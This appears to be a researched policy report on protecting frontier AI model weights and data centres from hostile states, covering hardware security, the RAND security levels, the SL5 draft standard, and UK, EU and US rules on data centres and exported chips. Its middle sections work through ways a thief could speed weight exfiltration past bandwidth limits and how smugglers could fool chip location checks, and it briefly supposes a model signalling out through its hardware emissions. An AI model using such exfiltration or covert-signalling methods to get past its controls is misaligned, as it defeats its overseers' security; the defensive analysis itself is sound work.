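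A customer can check the accelerators but not the switch that connects them. On an eight-accelerator B300 server, the operator can rent two accelerators to one customer and two to another, and the operator's software decides where their traffic may go. Yin and Wang found that the customer gets no signed evidence about this software or its routing tables. Encryption should limit the damage from misrouted traffic, but the customer still has to trust the operator to keep the two groups apart. Closing this gap would require changing Nvidia's switch software and possibly its hardware.

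The UK government has not published any results on detecting intruders on these links, and the task is difficult. Two accelerators in Yin and Wang's tests exchanged 510 gigabytes a second, or about 1.8 million gigabytes an hour, so an operator cannot record everything and study it later. If the link is encrypted, a device in the middle also could not read the data.

A monitor could track which machines communicate, how much they send and when. This might work well for training, where the same pattern repeats thousands of times and an unusual transfer would stand out. But training software also regularly saves a full copy of the model to storage, which looks much like theft in the traffic data. Operators can collect some of this data from existing network switches, but they depend on the makers of accelerators and interconnects for more detail.

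Confidential computing makes some monitoring harder. In confidential mode, Nvidia's software turns off detailed tracing of the accelerator's activity and restricts its precise timers, because an attacker could use both to infer secrets. These restrictions also keep that information from defenders. Gekker and colleagues call for monitoring tools that work within these limits. Such a tool might report that an accelerator ran an unapproved program without revealing anything about the data, although accelerator makers would have to decide which facts are safe to release.

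### A sealed module for the weights

Confidential computing depends on a long chain of drivers, firmware and processors, and one weak part may be enough for an attacker. A secure weight module would replace most of that chain with a single device. In Gekker and colleagues' proposal, the module would store the weights and do all the calculation inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would take in prompts and return answers, and the hardware would have no command for exporting the weights.

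Inside the module, one area of memory would hold the weights, and engineers could write to it only once. A second area would hold prompts and intermediate results, with fixed connections between the two. A separate circuit would check for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Banks already use hardware security modules similarly to guard encryption keys, but those devices perform a few simple operations on small keys. A weight module would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator.

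No such module exists, and Gekker and colleagues think a finished one is probably several years away. Specialist firms have estimated that developing a case that can resist a well-resourced state would alone take 18 months to four years. The suggested target is a slowdown of less than 10%, but nobody can say whether that is realistic without a prototype.

Large models present another problem. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least four modules of that size, with secure links between them. This would remove some of the simplicity that makes the idea attractive.

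The module would also protect only finished models, because it could not train new ones. A customer could still use its answers to train an imitation of the model. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem that engineers must solve before the module can deliver its full benefit.

An operator could install the modules in an existing data centre but could not convert its current accelerators. Nvidia or another accelerator designer would have to build a new product, possibly for only a handful of customers. Those customers would also need to settle who holds the keys. The manufacturer usually holds them for today's protected processors, but a government might not accept this for its most sensitive models.

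### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the holder of the key can read the result. A data centre could then run a model without having readable weights or prompts, and a spy with full control of the server would learn very little.

Computing on encrypted data takes far more memory and computation than computing on unencrypted data. With typical settings for CKKS, a widely used scheme, one encrypted package holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 25 megabytes, about 375 times the 64 kilobytes that the same numbers would need in an ordinary 16-bit format. Multiplying two such packages takes roughly 3,000 multiplications of large whole numbers for each multiplication needed without encryption.

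Each encrypted multiplication adds a little random noise. After a number of multiplications, the computer has to refresh the encrypted data before the noise makes it unrecoverable, which is one of the slowest steps. Some parts of a language model use functions other than addition and multiplication, and programmers have to replace these with approximations.

Homomorphic encryption can hardly compete yet with confidential computing, which usually slows computing by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not ready for the scale and speed that AI services need. Specialised chips should help, but even a chip that made homomorphic encryption 100 times faster would leave it about 30 times slower than ordinary computing.

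Homomorphic encryption is also an awkward way to protect weights from theft. If a developer encrypts a model with its own key, the answers are encrypted with that key too, and the developer has to decrypt each one before the user can read it. The method works better for a hospital that wants to send private records to someone else's model, provided the model is small and the hospital can tolerate slow answers.

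### Checking what goes in and out

Militaries and intelligence agencies use cross-domain solutions to connect secret networks to less secret ones. A typical device ends the incoming connection, reduces the message to a simple format, checks it against strict rules and builds a new message on the other side. An attacker therefore cannot open an ordinary network connection through the device, and code hidden in a document is less likely to reach the other network. Some devices use hardware that can send data in only one direction.

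The UK government wants to adapt these devices to AI and make them a standard product. It considers Britain strong in this field, but so far it has only stated the aim. The device would sit between the users and the protected network that holds the model. It should be fast enough for text, since eight accelerators in confidential mode produced at most about 5,700 tokens a second in the B200 tests, or roughly 23 kilobytes of English. Training data and whole models are far bigger, and a device that inspects every byte could slow their transfer.

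Deciding what counts as safe is harder. A device can confirm that a message contains only plain text of a permitted length, but it cannot easily detect whether the text will make the model misbehave or whether an odd-looking answer contains hidden data. Thiergart and colleagues call detecting hostile content an open research problem and consider today's best methods inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They want developers to hold outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it. This is feasible for a training set but too slow for a chatbot whose users expect an answer in seconds.

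Model developers control the last of the eight areas almost entirely. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a service could return only the few most likely tokens instead of its full list of probabilities, withhold the model's reasoning, add a little noise to the output or look for suspicious patterns in the questions. These are all software changes that make imitating the model slower and more expensive but do not prevent it.

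## How strong must the protection be against a hostile state?

Specialists usually describe an AI system's protection using the five Security Levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
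| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
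| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight layers |

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. It then generally assigned the defence against an attack to the security level for the least capable attackers who could carry it out. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states.

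SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how badly a state wants the model. A leading agency can run more than 100 standard operations a year but can give only a handful top priority. A developer therefore has to guess where it ranks among a foreign government's targets, because it has no good way to find out.

RAND is also less confident about the highest security levels. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore closer to an informed guess than the lower levels, which make a good checklist.

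The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a data centre could score well on it and still be easy to shut down. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an outside report's prediction that China would delay the generators and transformers American operators would need for repairs after sabotage.

### Where developers stand

Where leading developers rank on RAND's scale is not public, according to Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Several developers have published policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models, and these policies often name the attackers the developers want to keep out. When RAND looked at the policies in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

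The outside report that Time covered in 2025 found that neither AI developers nor existing data centres could stop a capable state from stealing weights. Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. A developer that allowed it would miss one of RAND's SL2 measures, and guarding its data centre well would not make up for this, because a thief could steal the worst-protected copy.

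These assessments may be out of date, and developers have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses. But this secrecy means that governments and customers have to take a developer's word for its security unless an independent assessor can inspect it.

### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed public plan for reaching SL5 is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort begun in March 2025. About 100 engineers and security specialists work on the technical side, and a group of industry security leaders advises them. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

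The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The draft adds requirements to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use.

The assumed attacker has about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, techniques years ahead of public knowledge, and access that a state has built up over decades. A billion dollars would pay 1,000 people $250,000 a year for four years. A state might plausibly spend that much to get a model that could do AI research by itself, which is the draft's main case.

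The developer would work on an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network could include several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link would need two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. This is a big change from current practice, because the developer could not sell a model to the public from this network. If it sold the same model from an ordinary data centre, a thief could steal it from there.

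Inside the air-gapped network, the most valuable weights would be kept in weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for the machines that train, run or study the model. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there. Researchers could not experiment with new code in the enclaves as they normally do, but they could try it elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

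Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and no network could connect two enclaves directly. Staff would move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model at several sites. The industry, however, is moving towards such training. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train together in nearly real time. The draft suggests that sites might instead exchange updates by drive once a day. If a training step took 14 seconds, as in one of the B200 tests, each site would take about 6,000 steps between deliveries, and nobody has shown that a leading model would train well that way.

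### Windowless rooms and vetted staff

The buildings would follow American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, without windows unless a safety code required them. Staff would enter one at a time through two interlocking doors, and could not bring in phones or other wireless devices or make video calls inside.

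Shielding would keep electromagnetic signals from escaping. Racks in the weight enclaves would need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues want this partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the emissions of its own hardware. The same shield would also stop a human spy with a receiver, a threat that sounds less far-fetched.

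The developer would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The developer would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the upper levels would also be interviewed, have to report foreign contacts and travel to the company, and accept limits on where they could work next. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights.

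One of the access rules looks unworkable. Only people at the highest level could enter a secure area without an escort, and even they would always need a second authorised person present. But every terminal on the air-gapped network must be in a secure area. Taken literally, the rules would require hundreds of ordinary researchers to pass the strictest vetting or work all day beside an escort. A later draft will probably need a middle category, perhaps for offices with access to the network but not to the enclaves.

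### Chips that do not exist yet

Current accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements because they rely on the server's main processor for protection, are not guaranteed to resist physical attacks, and cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations to copy data out. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check each other's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the server to confirm their identities.

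Buyers have to ask for such features years before delivery, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. Accelerators due in 2028 are probably well into design already. If they lack the features, a developer could build the rooms and vet the staff by the target date but still not have suitable chips.

Several other questions remain open:

- whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help
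- whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in training data
- whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state at all
- how separate the power and cooling of the secure areas must be
- whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings

The last of these could easily undermine the others, because a security chief deciding whether a billion-dollar data centre passes will be under pressure to approve it.

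### How long does it take to steal a trillion weights?

The draft's simplest defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. It works even if nobody notices the theft, because the thief still has to get the whole file through a narrow link. The time needed is:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ speed of the link in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each has 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could send them out in 80 seconds, which is too fast for a guard to react. At 1 megabit per second, sending them would take about 93 days. The draft does not set a speed, so the 1 megabit limit is only an example.

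A thief can shorten the 93 days in several ways, although some of them carry a price.

| What the thief does | Bits to send | Total speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 8 trillion | 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| Compresses each weight to 4 bits first | 4 trillion | 1 megabit per second | 46 days |
| Compresses, then takes only a quarter | 1 trillion | 1 megabit per second | 12 days |
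| Copies a quarter from each of four enclaves | 8 trillion | 4 megabits per second | 23 days |
| Uses a tenth of the link, to avoid notice | 8 trillion | 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years |

Compression is the easiest of these. Engineers routinely shrink finished models to run them on cheaper hardware, and the smaller versions often work nearly as well. However, the thief would have to compress the model inside the enclave, where only signed code is supposed to run.

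A quarter of a model usually doesn't work on its own. But a thief who already had an earlier version might need only the parts that had changed, or could take the most useful parts and retrain the rest. There appears to be no published measurement of how much of a leading model a thief needs, so anyone who sets the limit should assume that a thief needs less than the whole model.

The developer also needs to get useful work out of the enclave. Text takes up roughly 32 bits per token, and the fastest server in the B200 tests produced about 5,700 tokens a second in confidential mode, so a link of 1 megabit per second could carry the output of about five such servers. A developer with 1,000 of them would need about 180 megabits per second, and a link that fast could carry out all the weights in about 12 hours. A trillion-weight model would probably produce text more slowly than the smaller models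 in those tests and so need slightly less capacity, but images and video would need far more than text.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of the output inside the enclave. The developer could delete the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, send out a summary of the results, or release only a plan that weaker models outside would carry out. If 99% of the text stayed inside, the 1,000 servers would need 1.8 megabits per second, and the theft would take 51 days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this defence works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

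The specialists RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they would achieve little and severely harm legitimate work. Both views can be right about different businesses. A laboratory that uses its model for internal research may need only a few pages of conclusions a day, but a chatbot company sells its model's output, so a tight limit would put it out of business.

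Even a tight limit mostly just delays a theft. If a model is nine months ahead of its rivals, a theft that takes 93 days uses up a third of that lead, and an attacker prepared to work for years would accept the wait. The developer has those 93 days to notice the theft, but this helps only if someone is watching the link. The limit does not apply to encrypted drives moved between sites, so for those the developer has to rely on its keys and on the two people who sign for the drive.

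The bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on some of these secrets in a short conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen. A 3,000-character page of notes would cross the 1 megabit per second link in about a fortieth of a second.

### High-security data centres for the US government

In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. According to the text in AGORA, they must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. The White House told the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, to lead work with industry on new technical standards for these centres. It also asked agencies to adopt more classified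 computing systems for AI. The passages on standards and classified computing set no deadlines.

The main public result came a year later, in July 2026, when Guo of NIST and Tomlinson of CAISI published their draft. They accepted comments until 25 September. They list threats and offer basic recommendations, such as recording every query and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into use. They also count AI agents as insiders because agents act on their own. They describe the work as a foundation for later guidelines.

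Guo and Tomlinson's draft is therefore not yet the standard the White House asked for. An operator could follow it fully without knowing whether the data centre would withstand an attack by a hostile state. The draft also covers only the computing environment, although a state would probably also attack through the building, the suppliers or the staff. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies may have gone further in classified documents, but those would help only military sites, not a commercial developer whose staff cannot read them.

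RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more specific design. In 2024 RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible", but the new paper says operators can build an SL5 site now with proven technologies. The site would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical parts behave as designed.

RAND became more optimistic partly because the new design does much less. It only runs finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. The individual components may be proven, but RAND advises operators to begin detailed design and prototypes, so the complete system is still unproven. An intelligence agency analysing secret reports with a finished model could accept these limits, but a developer that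 changes its model every day could not. That developer's unreleased models may be the ones a foreign state wants most.

### Should developers prepare for SL5 now?

The best argument for starting early is that some protections are very hard to add later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, argues that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and is sometimes the only option. An operator can install monitoring software in a finished data centre, but cannot easily put a continuous metal shield around 50,000 running accelerators. IAPS also expects companies to spend too little on security, because a theft would harm national security and other companies as well as the victim.

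Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for the United States to make SL5 a national project. These calls are not fully independent, because a small group of people who know each other well has produced much of the public case for SL5. Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both RAND's 2024 report and the priorities paper by Gekker and colleagues, and the SL5 draft thanks Gekker and two of Gekker's coauthors on that paper. Some people in the group also sell security services to AI developers. They may still be right, but a government should want a second opinion from people outside the group.

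Critics can reasonably object that nobody has shown that AI models need protection strong enough to stop a hostile state. RAND counts one or two leaks of what were then leading models, from Meta and the French developer Mistral, but neither required the abilities of a state intelligence service. Simpler controls on who received copies might have prevented both. RAND replies that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years and that governments keep many others secret. That is a fair point about the evidence, but the same reasoning could be used to justify almost any amount of spending.

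How urgently this protection is needed depends on how fast AI improves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* justifies the work with predictions that AI could match people's general abilities within one to three years. If progress slows, developers will have bought expensive rooms to guard models that soon have free equivalents. If it doesn't, the Task Force's dates may be too late. The draft cites Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. That would happen in 2027 or early 2028, before the first SL5 sites were ready or just as they became ready.

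The burden of this protection is harder to judge because the draft gives no price. Much of it may come from slower research rather than construction. RAND's specialists disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. If only one developer adopted these rules, it could also fall behind a less careful rival, whose model would then be a more valuable target for theft.

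The Task Force's plan to prepare now and decide later addresses much of this. A developer can ask for security features in its next chips, choose a site with room for guards and shielding, and start vetting key staff without slowing research much. It can put off the air gap and the ban on interactive coding until it has a model that justifies them. Preparing early seems sensible for the few developers that might build such a model, but wasteful for the rest.

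The six-month switch is a weak point in the plan. A spy already inside the ordinary network could copy the model before the developer moved it, or hide something in the software that moved with it. The developer would have to treat everything from that network as suspect, and checking it might take longer than six months. The developer would also need to recognise the dangerous model early, while tests of its abilities were still ambiguous.

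Most developers have more urgent work at lower security levels. RAND generally advises organisations to implement one level properly before spending heavily on the next, and to start early only on measures that take years. For example, a company that has model weights on laptops should remove them before it orders shielded racks.

### What only governments can supply

A company can check criminal records, call references and ask an applicant about foreign contacts, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether the applicant has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance, and doubt that it is enough against the attacker they assume. Governments could help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law.

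Security clearances also have problems. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and the draft does not settle how to screen them to the same standard. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. A clearance also does not guarantee loyalty or competence, since RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches.

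Developers also cannot easily produce their own threat intelligence. An intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service is targeting and which flaws it exploits. Gekker and colleagues' participants ranked the sharing of threat and incident information second in importance, and the paper counts classified intelligence as part of this. The American plan also proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. A warning is most useful when it names the flawed device, but that detail may reveal to the attacker how the agency found out. Developers also need a few employees with security clearance who can receive the warning and are allowed to act on it.

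Governments also control some equipment. NSA-certified encryption devices meet a higher standard than the draft requires, but they are available only to government bodies and their contractors. The same is broadly true of the Pentagon's list of trusted chip factories. Neither would solve the accelerator problem, but better encryption devices could help with the long-distance links that the draft expresses uncertainty about.

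Nearly all the rules in the draft are American, from the design of the rooms to the certification of the encryption devices. To keep the same weights in Britain, a developer would need the British government to provide equivalent vetting and inspection, and the US government to accept them. If the host country's own intelligence service wanted the weights, the government vetting the guards would also be the likely thief.

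## What conditions do governments place on data centres and exported chips?

No government appears to require commercial data centres to withstand attacks by a hostile state, and high-security standards such as the SL5 draft are voluntary. Operators in the EU must take basic precautions and report serious incidents quickly, and Britain is close to passing a similar law. The United States has no general security law for private data centres. Its strongest influence is over chips, because most builders of AI data centres want American accelerators and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to their export licences.

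### Britain's cyber security bill

The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more official help in a crisis but imposes no legal duties. The current cyber security regulations, from 2018, give cloud computing companies security duties for the servers they rent out, but don't cover companies that only provide the building, power and cooling.

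The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this, but it was not yet law at the end of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Ministers also have to write detailed regulations and set start dates, so operators probably won't face every duty as soon as the bill passes.

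As introduced in November 2025, the bill covers data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for its own use. One of Nvidia's eight-accelerator B200 servers draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so 70 of them, with 560 accelerators, would reach the lower threshold. A site that trains leading models would far exceed both thresholds.

Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems, supervised by Ofcom, the communications regulator. After a serious incident, they would have 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours to send a fuller report, with both also going to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them, and keep them informed.

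The bill would also widen the range of incidents that operators must report. The 2018 regulations focus on harm to the service, but copying a model's weights doesn't interrupt the service. Business Quarter reports that the new duty would cover significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediate disruption. An operator that caught someone copying weights from its servers would probably have to report it.

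The bill still leaves a gap in reporting when an AI developer rents space and installs its own servers. If a thief gets in through the developer's software, the building's operator may never find out, and the developer would have to report the break-in only if it also provided a service that the bill regulates, such as cloud computing. The bill gives model weights as such no special protection.

The bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover is above £425 million, so a company with a turnover of £50 billion could in theory be fined £2 billion. The limit is £10 million or 2% for lesser breaches, and £17 million or 10% for disobeying a national security direction from the government.

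Ministers have kept proposing additions to the bill. In August, they floated new measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). In October, they put forward an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so any duties specific to AI are further off than the rest of the bill.

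HM Treasury published another set of expectations in October, *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Its five headings cover strengthening Britain's security, lowering electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards and jobs. The covenant is a policy paper, so it doesn't carry the bill's fines.

### The European Union

The EU regulates data centre security mainly through NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, though several were late. It generally covers commercial data centre providers with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. Their senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures. A separate EU regulation sets detailed requirements for areas such as backups, suppliers and physical access.

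| | UK regulations of 2018 | UK bill, as introduced | EU NIS2 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres covered | None as such, though cloud services are covered | From 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if only for the owner's use | Commercial providers of medium size or larger |
| First report | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | No fixed deadline | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, with a final report after a month |
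| Highest ordinary fine | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of turnover | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

The British bill is partly an attempt to catch up with NIS2, but it would cover more private sites, because NIS2's data centre category excludes those that a company runs purely for itself. A 500 megawatt site that an AI developer built in France for its own research could fall outside that category, but the bill would clearly cover the same site in Britain.

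Another EU law, the AI Act, covers some of that gap. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to provide adequate cyber security for the model and its "physical infrastructure". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Unusually, the duty depends on the model rather than the type of data centre. But "adequate" is open to interpretation, and the duty applies only to models that a company puts on the European market. It might not cover a developer that kept its best model for internal research, which is the situation that worries the SL5 Task Force most.

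### American land, permits and equipment

US conditions for data centres and chips depend more on what a company wants from the government. A July 2025 executive order speeds up federal permits for large data centres, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and opens federal land to them. The order sets no specific cybersecurity standard.

It also cancelled an order that President Joe Biden had signed six months earlier, which would have required companies leasing federal sites for AI data centres to adopt security measures for the AI work done there. Federal agencies can still write such terms into a lease, but the terms would bind only the company that signed it.

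The rules on equipment are stricter. Under a 2018 law, federal agencies may not contract with companies that rely on telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese manufacturers. The large American cloud companies all sell to the government, so the law in effect covers most of the industry. The Commerce Department does not appear to have used its power over imports from foreign adversaries to impose a general ban on Chinese equipment in data centres.

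### Conditions on exported chips

An American company needs a licence to sell advanced accelerators to China, and since October 2023 it has needed one for most Gulf states too. Britain and other close allies have generally been exempt.

China can still get some of these chips legally. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, Washington was licensing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, case by case. When the Commerce Department opened this route in January, it required independent tests in the United States to confirm the chips' performance, capped a product's sales to China at half its American volume, and required buyers to show that they had adequate security procedures. These conditions were mostly about who would use the chips and weren't designed to protect anything that a Chinese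 developer might run on them.

The Gulf agreements are harder to judge because their detailed terms are secret. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. That November, the Commerce Department allowed two AI companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them. Outsiders therefore don't know how often anyone inspects the sites, whether customers need approval, or what happens after a breach.

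The Gulf terms may resemble those of an earlier American scheme, though this is a guess. In October 2024, the Commerce Department created a status for trusted foreign data centres, which could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and network security, name their customers and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

The main concern behind these conditions seems to have been the diversion of chips to China. That made sense when officials negotiated the Gulf deals in 2025. After the drone strikes of March 2026, an American developer with model weights in the Gulf might care more about air defence and keeping copies of its data in another region. No published condition covers either.

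The American AI Exports Program, created by another executive order in July 2025, is meant to sell whole packages of chips, models and software abroad, much like the "full stack" in the US-UK deal. A consortium seeking government backing must include measures to secure its AI models and systems, and must explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The order sets no minimum level of protection, but government backing does not exempt a consortium from export licensing.

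### Finding a chip by its delay

Licences help only if the chips stay where the buyer said they would. Location verification can check this remotely. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number from a known place. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

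The random number stops the chip's owner from replaying an old answer, and the signature shows that the answer came from something that holds the chip's key. The delay limits how far away that thing can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

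Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China proper, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds in 10 milliseconds is not there. Even if a smuggler had built a radio link, on which signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, the limit would be 1,500 km, still short of Hainan. But the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, both within 1,000 km, so the test doesn't prove that it is in Singapore.

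The method is much harder to use near a border. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from China. To show that it hadn't crossed the border, a chip near Hanoi would have to answer a landmark in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment and the signing could easily take longer than that, in which case an honest data centre would fail the test. Several landmarks can narrow down the position, but only if some of them are close.

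A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so a smuggled chip can be made to look further away than it is, but not closer. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a small computer near the landmark. *TEE.fail* describes a related attack that did not involve extracting an accelerator's key.

The most common problem for inspectors is likely to be a chip that doesn't respond to a location check. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. It could even be in a very secure data centre, since a chip on an air-gapped network can't respond to a server on the internet. That data centre would need its own on-site landmark server or a human inspector.

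Knowing a chip's location doesn't identify who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) lists remote access among lawmakers' worries, along with smuggling through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Governments would have to address remote access by checking customers.

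### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring chip makers to verify where their products end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, had not become law by 9 December 2026, but it is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on course to pass the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

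The proposed requirement has become weaker since 2025, and its deadline has become longer. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms in exported chips. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version also allows a year, but requires only reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

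Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so timed signals are optional. An attestation here is a statement by the company, so it could be much weaker than the signed evidence a machine produces.

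*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a non-lawyer who wants stronger controls, finds two faults in the March version of the Act. One is that the text mentions "periodic" audits, but inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice so that the owner can't move the evidence first. This criticism seems right, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

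The bill's other fault is its slow timetable. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, basic mechanisms might not be in place until December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones and up to two more years to require them, but many of the chips that worry Congress today will be old by 2030.

In the March version, the duty applies to chips exported "to or within a foreign country", which, taken literally, includes Britain. A British operator with no connection to China might have to accept inspections or location checks on its American accelerators, and perhaps again if it sold them to another British company.

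The same defence bill includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. These licences would address evasion that location checks miss.

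### The case for tracking chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that export controls do little if buyers can ship the chips on to China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, points out that location verification was already in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

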